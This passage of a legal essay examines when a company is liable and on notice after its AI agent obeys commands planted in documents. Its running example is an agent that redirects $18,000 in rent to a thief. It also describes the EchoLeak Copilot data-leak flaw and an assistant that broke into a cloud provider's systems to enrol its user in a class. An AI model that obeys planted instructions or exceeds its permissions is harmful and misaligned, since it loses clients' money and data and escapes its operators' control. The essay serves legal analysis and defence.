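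### The deployer's duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to their risk. It puts most duties on the "provider", usually the company that builds the agent product, and fewer on the deployer. Article 26 lists the deployer's main duties for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Suppose the property manager also uses an agent to sort job applications. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the agent according to the provider's instructions. The company must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions, ensure that input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell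 applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

If the company has reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. "Reason to consider" is a low threshold, because it requires neither proof nor an actual loss. After a serious incident, the company must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authority and others in the supply chain.

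It is less clear which failures count as a danger to fundamental rights. Suppose one applicant's CV contains a command to rank that applicant first, and the agent obeys. The other applicants lose a fair chance at the job, but not every unfair decision violates a fundamental right. If the agent instead sent their records to a stranger, it would put their right to data protection at risk, and the company would have a much clearer duty to suspend the agent.

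National authorities may fine a company that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, but the Act gives them no claim for damages.

### When Article 26 starts to apply

These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. No company can therefore be in breach of Article 26 yet. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service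 updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management for providers.

Some agents will stay outside the amended Act even after those dates. The Act covers a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties start to apply. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before then. A company could therefore buy a hiring agent in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26, because the same product first went on sale in 2027.

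Developers update agent products often, though, and the amendments do not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design. There is a good case that it does, because a new model can greatly change how often the agent obeys planted commands.

### Which agents are high-risk

According to the National Law Review, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that sorts job applicants is therefore covered. An agent built only to pay rent to landlords is not, even though it can send $18,000 to a thief. If the property manager also had an agent assess whether prospective tenants are creditworthy, that agent could be covered. The list is based on the subject of the decision and does not take into account how easily a stranger can misdirect the agent or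 how much money it controls.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because a buyer can apply the same product to rent, hiring or both. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

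On that reading, a property manager that buys a general office agent and uses it only to pay rent might still be the deployer of a high-risk system. That would be odd, and the guidelines will not be binding even when final. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company can also take on the provider's heavier duties by changing what an agent is for. If the property manager turned its payments agent into a hiring agent, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider would have to tell the property manager about the system's known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, but a customer that does so anyway still takes on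 the provider's duties.

Part of the AI Act still applies to the payments agent. Article 4 requires every deployer to take measures that support the "AI literacy" of the staff who operate its systems, meaning their ability to use AI with an understanding of its risks. Since the 2026 amendments, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. It would be sensible for the property manager to teach the staff who work with the agent that an attachment can contain commands, but the Act does not require those staff to watch for commands.

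### Whether deployers must carry out the oversight that providers design

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build oversight measures into a high-risk system or to specify measures for the deployer, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that nothing obliges the deployer to put those measures into practice. They consider the deployer's duty to follow instructions too general to clearly cover complex oversight mechanisms, and they read its duty to monitor as passive observation, with suspension if a risk arises. If they are right, the Act requires the least of the deployer, even though the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

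The text of the Act, however, suggests that a deployer required to follow the instructions for use must also carry out the human oversight measures in them. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe these measures. Article 14(3), in the version that the law firm activeMind.legal publishes, refers to measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This freedom concerns how a company implements the measures, such as which staff it assigns, and would make little sense if the company could ignore them.

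If the instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, a company that lets the agent reject applicants by itself breaches Article 26. The criticism is stronger when the instructions are vague, because a provider that recommends only "regular monitoring" leaves its customers with little to implement beyond appointing competent people. Gardhouse and colleagues accept in a footnote that Article 26 may require real-time auditing if the instructions do. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 26, which may settle how much detail providers have to give.

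Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the prescribed oversight would work on agents, and they are more persuasive here. People cannot easily follow software that acts faster than they can read. An automatic stop works only if someone has specified its trigger in advance, and reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. A recruiter can reconsider a rejected application, but the property manager may be unable to reverse the $18,000 payment once the money has left the thief's account.

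### Securities firms

American brokerage firms already have a written duty to supervise their staff, and their regulator has applied it to AI. That regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system, with written procedures, that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks this rule.

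The rule covers the activities of "associated persons", and an AI agent is not one. But the written procedures must also cover the firm's types of business, so a firm must still supervise work that it moves from a clerk to an AI agent. FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules are technology-neutral. For example, a firm that uses generative AI to review its staff's e-mail should have procedures that address the model's reliability and accuracy.

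In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority that the user intended, and make chains of decisions that are difficult to audit. It suggested that firms consider monitoring what their agents can access, deciding where a person must be involved, tracking agents' actions, and restricting what they may do. The report creates no new legal requirements, but its suggestions show what an examiner is likely to ask about under Rule 3110.

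An older part of Rule 3110 is more relevant to the missing rent. It requires firms to have procedures for sending customers' money to third parties and for changing customers' account information. The procedures must include a documented way to confirm the transaction with the customer, notify the customer or follow up. If an agent changed a customer's bank details because of an attachment, and the customer received no message, the firm would clearly have difficulty showing that it had followed the rule. The property manager is not a FINRA member and need not comply, but its landlords could cite the rule as a precaution that another industry handling clients' money has adopted.

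FINRA can discipline a firm for an inadequate supervisory system even if nobody it supervises broke a rule, so it doesn't matter whether software can commit a tort.

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, which bind lawyers once a state adopts them, often with changes. Model Rule 5.3, which covers help from people who are not lawyers, requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep these helpers' conduct compatible with a lawyer's duties. A lawyer who directly supervises a helper must make similar efforts. A partner or supervisor also becomes responsible for a helper's misconduct if they learn of it in time to avoid its consequences but fail to take reasonable remedial action. The state can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks the rule.

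The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024). Managing lawyers must set clear policies on how the firm may use AI tools, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow their professional duties when using the tools. Staff need training in the tools' risks. The opinion also draws on earlier ABA advice that lawyers should investigate how an outside vendor protects confidential information and whether it will report a breach.

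*Formal Opinion 512* thus focuses on the people who use a tool and the company that supplies it. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) comes closer to treating the tool itself as an assistant. It acknowledges that Florida's version of Rule 5.3 defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but finds many of the standards for human assistants useful for AI too. Ayres and Balkin reason similarly about negligence.

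Suppose a law firm's agent reads documents from the opposing side, obeys a command in one of them, and sends a client's confidential file to a stranger. If a partner learns of this in the morning and the agent is still reading the opponent's documents in the afternoon, the duty to take remedial action is the clearest basis for discipline. Disconnecting the agent from e-mail might satisfy that duty if it prevents further disclosures, since the duty does not specifically require taking the agent out of use.

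### Security of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the payments agent whether or not the AI Act does. A tenant's passport is personal data, and so are a landlord's bank details if the landlord is an individual. Article 32 requires a company that processes such data to take technical and organisational security measures appropriate to the risk. When choosing these measures, the company must consider the state of the art, their cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm. It must also have a process for regularly testing whether they work.

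The risks the company must consider include unauthorised disclosure and alteration of personal data. An agent that sends a passport to a stranger discloses personal data, and one that replaces a landlord's account number alters them. For a property manager in the EU, Article 32 is therefore the closest rule to a general duty to supervise the payments agent, and it has applied since 2018. The Article also requires the company to ensure that people with access to personal data process them only on its instructions. That requirement is limited to natural persons, but the general duty of security covers software too.

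What counts as appropriate security will change as defences improve. Once a safeguard such as Anthropic's probes for planted commands is widely available and cheap, companies will find it harder to justify leaving it off. Companies can already require approval for changes to bank details without any new technology.

A breach of Article 32 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Victims can also claim compensation under Article 82. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which arose from an attack on the Bulgarian tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove inadequate security. But the organisation holding the data must prove that its measures were appropriate, and it cannot escape liability merely because an outsider caused the harm. A victim's well-founded fear that their data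 will be misused can count as damage.

This is more helpful than ordinary negligence law to the tenant whose passport the agent sent away. A landlord who is an individual could also reasonably argue that the missing $18,000 is damage caused by insecure processing of their bank details. A corporate landlord has no such claim, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

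Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) would have come closer than any other American state law to requiring general supervision of AI. It covered companies that used AI to make, or substantially help to make, important decisions about people in fields such as employment, lending and housing. The law would have required them to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and review each system every year. Courts would have presumed that a company that complied had used reasonable care, unless evidence showed otherwise.

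The legislature postponed the act and then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) before those duties took effect. The new law, which applies from January 1, 2027, removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly about informing people. Companies must give notice that they use automated technology in an important decision, explain an adverse result, and give people a chance to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. The state attorney general enforces these duties.

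A property manager that uses an agent to choose tenants would have to comply, but the law does not cover paying rent to landlords. Even for tenant selection, human reconsideration is a poor substitute for monitoring because it begins only after a rejected applicant objects, and an applicant has no way of knowing that a planted command led the agent to favour someone else.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

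Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, January 2026) is voluntary and carries no penalty of its own. It recommends that companies decide which tasks suit an agent and restrict its access to tools and data accordingly. It also recommends that people approve significant actions, especially irreversible ones, and that companies check whether those people have started approving everything by habit. Companies should also test agents before use, introduce them gradually, monitor them afterwards and be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

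These recommendations fit the property manager's case better than any of the binding rules. A company that followed them would probably have required a person to approve the change of bank details, since a payment to the wrong account is often irreversible. However, the company still chooses which actions need approval, and the framework is too general to establish how many of the company's 40,000 monthly messages someone should check.

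### Whether a breach proves negligence

| Rule | When it applies | Monitoring duty | Withdrawal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Use of a high-risk system, from December 2, 2027 at the earliest | Monitor as the instructions provide, with competent overseers and logs | Suspend use if there is reason to consider that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Business of a FINRA member firm | Supervise staff and business under written procedures | None stated |
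| ABA Model Rule 5.3 | Nonlawyer help, where a state has adopted the rule | Reasonable efforts to keep conduct within professional duties | Reasonable remedial action once a partner or supervisor knows of misconduct |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Processing of personal data | Test security measures regularly | None stated, but regulators can ban processing |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated technology in important decisions about people, from January 1, 2027 | No general duty; human reconsideration of adverse results | None stated |
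| Singapore framework | Voluntary | Recommends continuous monitoring | Recommends being able to take the agent offline |

In many American states, breaking a statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and the claimant is among the people it protects. California presumes negligence from such a breach, but the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. The claimant must still prove that the breach caused the loss.

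An American landlord will struggle to use this shortcut. FINRA's rule binds brokers, the ABA's rule binds lawyers, and Colorado's law protects people subject to decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Under the ABA's rules, a violation does not by itself create a claim or a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty, although it may be evidence of a breach. American courts have generally treated FINRA's rules similarly, as possible evidence of what a careful firm would do.

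In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code allows a claim for damages against someone who culpably breaks a law that protects other people, and the claim can cover purely financial loss. Courts have yet to decide whether Article 26 of the AI Act is such a law. If it is, a rejected job applicant might be able to sue a deployer that ignored the instructions for using its hiring agent, even though the Act itself provides no claim for damages.

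Under section 16 of the Restatement of Torts, compliance with a statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a court may still find that the defendant should have done more. Article 26(3) of the AI Act likewise does not affect a deployer's other duties under European and national law. A company that followed the provider's instructions has a good argument that it took reasonable care, as long as it had no reason to think the instructions inadequate. The argument is much weaker if there was already evidence in the company's own logs that the agent was following untrusted instructions.

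## Deciding whether one failure puts the company on notice

A company whose logs record its agent obeying a planted command may be on notice, meaning that it knows of a danger (actual notice) or should know of it (constructive notice) and so has a duty to act.

Suppose the thief sends the property manager the same attachment again, this time naming a second landlord, and the agent pays out another $18,000. The second landlord can argue that the first theft was a warning. The first landlord has no earlier theft to cite and must show that the company should have known of the danger from public information.

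### Employees who prove unfit

An employer commits negligent retention when it keeps a worker in a job that it knows, or should know, the worker is unfit to do. In *Garcia v. Duffy* (1986), the Florida District Court of Appeal described the fault as failing to "take further action such as investigating, discharge, or reassignment". An employer with notice therefore does not always have to dismiss the worker, and investigating what happened or moving the worker to another job may be enough.

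In one case, an employer was sued after its delivery driver punched a man who had accidentally run over the driver's dog. The driver had an assault charge from the 1960s and a night-prowling conviction from the 1970s, but the court upheld the dismissal of the claim. It reasoned that without some limit, employers would be liable for anything their staff did to anyone. The court held that an employer should be liable only if it brought the victim into contact with a worker whom it knew, or should have known, was predisposed to commit that kind of wrong.

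In *Yunker v. Honeywell* (Minnesota Court of Appeals, 1993), the employee had a much worse history. Honeywell rehired Randy Landin as a custodian after he served a prison sentence for strangling a co-worker. Over the next four years he sexually harassed women at work, challenged one colleague to a fight and threatened to kill another. Honeywell twice transferred him after confrontations. In July 1988 Kathleen Nesser, a colleague who had rejected him, found a death threat scratched on her locker. Honeywell accepted Landin's resignation on July 11, and eight days later he killed her outside her home.

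The court held that Honeywell had owed Nesser no duty when it rehired Landin, even though it knew about the first killing, because a maintenance job involved little contact with other people. The later incidents did create a duty, and the court left a jury to decide whether Honeywell had breached it. The judges contrasted Landin with an apartment manager who receives a passkey to tenants' homes and whom the employer must investigate before he starts. A single warning thus counts for more when the job gives the worker more opportunity to do harm, as it does for the apartment manager or an AI agent that can redirect clients' rent.

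The earlier conduct must also make the later harm foreseeable. LexPlug's *Island City Flying Serv. v. General Elec. Credit Corp*, a summary of a 1991 Florida Supreme Court case, describes an employer that knew its aircraft mechanic had poor attendance and a military discharge for a drug offence. The employer was not liable for the mechanic's later intentional wrong, because that history did not make it foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent once misread a digit has little warning that the agent will obey strangers. It has clear warning if the agent followed an instruction in an e-mail to forward a file, even if the file was harmless and nobody lost any money.

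With human staff, these questions of notice often do not matter, because the employer is vicariously liable anyway. In May 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court barred separate claims for negligent hiring, retention or supervision when the employer concedes vicarious liability for the employee's negligence. According to HCAMag's *Iowa Supreme Court bars negligent retention claims when vicarious liability is conceded* (2026), employers can now keep a worker's disciplinary record out of such trials. However, a company whose AI agent follows a thief's instructions will usually deny vicarious liability for software. If that defense succeeds, the landlord's case depends on the company's own fault, and the agent's past failures become central evidence.

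### Dangerous animals

In an 1889 case that the Minnesota Court of Appeals quoted in *Yunker*, the state's supreme court compared knowingly employing a vicious man to keeping a savage dog. The law on dogs is stricter. Under section 509 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who keeps a domestic animal and knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its class is liable for the resulting harm even if they took the utmost care. The dog need not have bitten anyone before, since an owner who has seen it lunge at visitors may already have reason to know that it is dangerous.

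This rule would fit agents badly even if a court were willing to extend it to software. All agents tend to obey planted commands to some degree, so the tendency is not abnormal in any one of them. Wild animals are a closer comparison, because their keepers are strictly liable even without an earlier incident. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, puts wild animals at the extreme end of his account of AI liability, where responsibility falls on whoever chose to keep something so risky. But accepting that comparison means adopting strict liability, under which the company is liable whether or not it had notice.

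### Earlier crimes on the same premises

A landowner may have to protect visitors from criminals, much as the property manager may have to protect landlords from thieves. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the Supreme Court of California considered a claim by a photo-shop employee who was raped at work by an intruder. She argued that the shopping centre should have hired security patrols.

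The court held that the owner had no duty to provide guards. Guards are expensive, and nobody can say how many would be adequate, so the court required a high degree of foreseeability. A claimant could rarely, if ever, show this without prior similar incidents of violent crime on the premises. Local crime statistics and people loitering around the shops were not enough. But the court accepted that a lower degree of foreseeability may be enough when simple means can prevent the harm. It also left open whether violent crime at a very similar business in the immediate vicinity could be enough.

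California's courts have sometimes required earlier incidents to closely resemble the later one before holding a defendant liable. According to LexPlug's *Sharon P. v. Arman, Ltd*, a building's owner had no duty to post guards against a sexual assault in the garage underneath, despite seven bank robberies on the ground floor. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), the state's supreme court found a childcare centre and its landlord not liable for a stranger's attack on the children, because no similar crime had occurred there before.

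Justice Stanley Mosk dissented in *Ann M.*, quoting at length from the court's decision eight years earlier in *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital*. He argued that if a claimant must show a prior incident, the first victim always loses and the landowner gets "one free assault". He also objected that courts would disagree about how similar, recent and nearby the earlier incident had to be.

### False payment requests

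Some courts have found that a single warning of payment fraud is enough to put a party on notice. One such decision, *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), concerned a $63,000 settlement. A federal appeals court relied partly on it in *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a dispute over a car dealer's redirected payment.

In *Bile*, the claimant's lawyer received an e-mail asking him to send the settlement to a bank account in London. He telephoned his client, learned that the request was false, and deleted the e-mail without telling the opposing lawyers. Two days later, they received a similar request that appeared to come from him, and they paid. The trial judge made the claimant bear the loss because a warning would have prevented it. The first attempt failed and cost nobody anything, but it put the claimant's lawyer on notice that someone was trying to steal the settlement.

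A suspicious request can also be a warning. In *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc* (2026), the Ohio Court of Appeals considered the case of a customer that had sent about $44,000 to a fraudster. According to Abshier, a lawyer who analysed the decision, the judges relied on warning signs in the request. It named an unfamiliar person as the beneficiary and a bank in New Mexico, although the supplier was in Maryland and had never used that account in almost two decades of business. The judges said that the customer should at least have telephoned. They did not decide whether Ohio should always place the loss on the party best able to prevent it, because neither side had challenged that rule.

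The National Law Review reports that a California trial court applied the same rule to a $475,000 settlement. The defendants' lawyers bore the loss because they had overlooked a change in the sender's email address.

These decisions help the first landlord. An unexpected instruction to change bank details is a warning sign that a payer should check, whether or not anyone has defrauded the company before. But the decisions mostly allocate a loss between two businesses that a fraudster deceived. They do not decide how a company must supervise a worker, and in each case a person had the chance to notice that something was wrong.

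### Three answers for agents

A deployer may be on notice before its own agent fails, because the weakness is public knowledge. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deployer knows or ought to know that such harm can occur, because there are published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on criminal law, proposes strict liability for users when an agent's crime results from a "common knowledge" risk. It lists prompt injection among the reasons an agent may depart from its user's instructions.

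Published tests describe how a particular agent behaves when someone attacks it. A company that installs that agent therefore has much more specific knowledge than a shop owner who reads crime statistics, which describe what strangers do in a neighbourhood. This difference answers a deployer who relies on *Ann M.* to argue that it knew only that agents sometimes fail. The court in that case did not think that a shop owner's general knowledge that crime exists justified a duty to hire guards.

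Another answer is that the first failure gives notice. This rule sets a clear starting point, and *Bile* supports it. After one failure, the company can no longer treat prompt injection as a problem that only other businesses have. It may still have to find out whether the cause was a planted command, an ordinary mistake or a dishonest employee, but *Garcia* requires an employer on notice to investigate.

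The third answer would require a pattern of failures. A company could cite the series of incidents in *Yunker* and argue that one bad result among hundreds of thousands of messages does not show that an agent is unfit. We would not normally call a clerk unfit because one skilled forger deceived him. But landlords who lost their rent while the pattern developed would bear that loss themselves.

I find it hard to defend any one of these answers for every precaution. *Ann M.* suggests a better approach, requiring stronger evidence of risk for more burdensome precautions. Public knowledge that agents can follow untrusted instructions should be enough to require a telephone call before an agent changes a landlord's bank details. One confirmed failure should be enough to require the company to investigate and to limit the agent more strictly in the meantime. A company might reasonably wait for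 more evidence before abandoning the agent, unless the first failure was so serious that another would be intolerable.

### What EchoLeak told other companies

The June 2025 disclosure of a flaw called EchoLeak shows how a company can be on notice without having suffered a failure. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's e-mails and documents. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, Microsoft describes the flaw as an "AI command injection" that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information. The security company Sophos, in *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs*, reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

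An attacker could have exploited the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action from the user. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, so customers did not have to install anything. The US government's cybersecurity agency also recorded no exploitation in its assessment for the GCVE entry, but it judged that attackers could automate the attack.

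Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025). Microsoft therefore had actual notice about five months before the public did. A customer who lost data in March could hardly have known about the flaw, and by the time customers could read about it in June, they had nothing left to repair.

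Willison pointed out that the same kind of attack had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributed it to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way of sending data out. A company could have checked its own agent for that combination, whichever developer had supplied it. After June 2025, a deployer whose agent had all three features would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a leak.

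EchoLeak concerned disclosure rather than payments, so it is better evidence for the tenant whose passport the agent sends away than for the landlord. The landlord would rely on later evidence, such as published attack success rates from tests that included unintended payments. Constructive notice depends on what a reasonable company in the property manager's position would have found out. The manager might argue that small companies do not read vulnerability databases, which is probably true. But a reasonable small company would at least read what the developer had published about known weaknesses in the software before giving it control of clients' money.

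### Foreseeing the type of harm

A company can be liable for a loss even if it could not have foreseen exactly how the loss would happen. IMDA's working group distinguished the risk that some harm will occur, the type of harm, and the manner in which it occurs. Courts consider the risk when deciding whether there was a duty of care, and the type when deciding which losses the claimant can recover. The manner is generally irrelevant. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), for example, a boy recovered damages for burns from a paraffin lamp that workmen had left by an open manhole, although nobody could have predicted the explosion that burned him.

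The group applied this to an agent that trades for a company and steals from other people's accounts, causing them financial losses. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money. Similarly, the property manager needed to foresee only that its agent might send a client's money to the wrong person, not the particular attachment or thief involved. That danger was already familiar when clerks did the work.

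Some members of the group took the broader view that, because agents are known to behave unexpectedly, everyone who builds or uses one might be taken to have foreseen and accepted that risk. They added that companies choose how much autonomy to allow, for instance by giving an agent a web browser. The opposing argument was that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone could define the type of harm. Alice's assistant broke into a cloud provider's computers to enrol her in a class, which was arguably an abnormal escalation from its everyday errands.

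The second position seems right to me as a general rule. If it were enough to foresee that something unexpected might happen, every harm would count as foreseeable. But the landlord does not need the broader argument, because developers and researchers have described both the weakness and the harm it can cause.

Legal scholars disagree about how much difficulty unpredictable agents create for liability law. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that tort law struggles because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticises the common assumption that AI is too exceptional for existing liability rules. Prompt injection is one of the easier cases for Herbosch's view, because a thief chose the harmful path and the company only had to anticipate that thieves would try to obtain the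 money.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, proposes changing the American rules for autonomous agents that cause personal injury. It attributes much of their unpredictability to developers, who often choose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can understand. Its proposal has three parts:

- Courts should keep the present law where its approach to foreseeability already favours claimants.
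- In deciding whether a duty exists, they should replace detailed inquiries into the facts with clear categories that favour claimants.
- They should still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote, so that liability does not become unlimited.

This would help someone an agent physically injured in a way nobody had predicted, but it would do little for the landlord, who has lost money and is suing a deployer. The property manager could also still argue that it took reasonable care, which is the more important dispute once the danger is known.

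### What one failure reveals

An agent's failure can reveal more than a clerk's. If one of five clerks falls for a forged letter, the other four might have noticed the forgery, and the deceived clerk will probably be more careful next time. Five copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools share a weakness, and they all stay vulnerable after a theft unless someone changes the software or gives them a record of what happened.

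The thief can also reuse the command that worked, so future messages are not a random sample of what strangers might send. This is a good reason to treat the second landlord's loss as foreseeable even if the agent resists nearly all other planted commands.

A failure at another company may be informative for the same reason. In *Ann M.*, the court mentioned crime at a similar business nearby as a possible source of notice. Two companies on different continents that run the same agent product with the same permissions may have more in common than two neighbouring shops. The comparison is weaker if only one of the companies requires approval for payments.

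Other features make a single failure less informative. A model's output can vary by chance, so an agent that obeyed a command once might refuse an identical one later. If the developer has replaced the model since the failure, the failure is poor evidence of how often the new model obeys such commands, but it still shows that thieves target the company and that its procedures let a payment through. The company cannot assume that the newer model is safer.

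The company should also look at what the agent did with the command, not only at the size of the loss. If the agent had obeyed a command in an attachment to add a meaningless sentence to a report, that would show that an outsider's text can control the agent, even though a manager might regard the incident as trivial. If the same agent can change bank details, the next command could cost $18,000.

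### Estimating the rate from one failure

After the first theft, the property manager knows that the agent obeyed one hostile command but not how many it ignored, so the manager cannot estimate a failure rate. Suppose the manager then searches a year of records and finds 50 hostile messages, of which the agent obeyed one.

The estimated failure rate is then 1 in 50, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 11%. Rates outside this range are hard to reconcile with what the company found. At the lower limit, an agent would obey at least one of 50 commands only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, it would obey one or none just as rarely.

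If the true rate is 2% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one more failure in the next 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But the chance is only about 2.5% at the lower end of the interval and more than 99% at the upper end. One failure therefore cannot tell the company whether another is likely. The table compares it with other results the company might have found:

| Commands obeyed out of 50 | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Chance of another failure in the next 50, at the estimated rate |
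|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.05% to 11% | 64% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 14% | 87% |
| 5 | 10% | 3% to 22% | 99% |

A company that has found no failures could still have a true failure rate of several per cent. The last figure in the table's first row is zero only because the estimated rate is zero. The table also weakens the case for waiting for a pattern, because a second failure changes the interval only slightly, while another landlord loses $18,000. By the fifth failure, the company could be confident that the rate was above about 3%, but its clients would have lost $90,000.

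One failure makes a very low failure rate harder to believe. An agent that obeyed 0.1% of planted commands, a rate a developer might publish, would obey at least one of 50 such commands only about 5% of the time. The property manager should therefore doubt that such a rate describes its own system. The failure does not disprove the developer's result, because the developer tested different commands under different conditions.

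The calculation depends on how the company found the 50 messages. The 2% figure would be too high if the search missed subtle commands that the agent ignored, and too low if it missed commands that the agent obeyed without any visible loss. If 40 of the messages were copies of one attachment, the company would also have much less independent evidence than 50 separate messages would provide.

A court could find another failure foreseeable even if its chance did not exceed 50%. In the passage Mosk quoted, foreseeability includes whatever is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a reasonably thoughtful person to take into account. Hilbert similarly notes that hijackers have seized only about 0.00005% of American flights since 1961, but that few people would call hijacking too rare to justify airport security. The severity of the harm matters as well as its frequency, so even a rate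 near the bottom of the property manager's interval could justify a cheap check on payments.

### Failures in an unread log

Suppose the agent's log records the attachment and the changed bank details from the first theft, but no employee of the property manager has read the log or noticed the theft. Whether the company is on notice depends on whose knowledge the law treats as the company's.

A company generally knows what its staff know. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal has notice of facts that its agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. If the first landlord telephones the accounts department about the missing rent, the company has notice even if the message never reaches a director. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, so its processing of the attachment does not give the company actual knowledge of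 the theft.

The second landlord would instead argue constructive notice. The Supreme Court of California recognised in *Ann M.* that a landowner must take reasonable care to discover crimes that are happening or likely to happen on its land. A Californian appeal court later reconsidered its own ruling in light of *Ann M.* and held that a business called Saska's had constructive notice of earlier incidents similar to an assault on one of its patrons (decision published on FindLaw).

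Courts have developed more detailed rules for cases in which customers slip and fall in shops. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a customer slipped on a puddle of milk, and nobody could prove how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court allowed the jury to infer from Kmart's failure to inspect the aisle that the milk had been there long enough for a careful employee to find it. Plaintiff Magazine's *Notice in premises-liability actions* advises claimants' lawyers to investigate how a shop operates, because this can show how often staff should have inspected it.

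A log is in some ways easier to inspect than a shop floor, because it lasts until someone deletes it and software can search it, but a company still needs time to review it. If the second attachment arrived ten minutes after the first, even a careful company might not have done so yet. If six weeks had passed, the company would have to explain why nobody had looked at changes to landlords' bank details.

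The second landlord would also have to show that a review would have revealed the problem. An agent can obey a planted command and still complete its assigned work, so a log that records only completed tasks might look normal. Comparing a list of changed bank details with landlords' confirmed requests would be much more likely to expose the problem. A company that chose not to keep such a list could not fairly use the lack of one as a defense.

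Managers may not know that an agent is in use. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. Drawing on company law, they argue that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves, and so ought to know about harm from even these agents. This asks a lot of directors if an employee deliberately hides the agent, but it is more convincing if the company has given nobody the job of finding out which software can access its clients' accounts.

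### Whether the law rewards not looking

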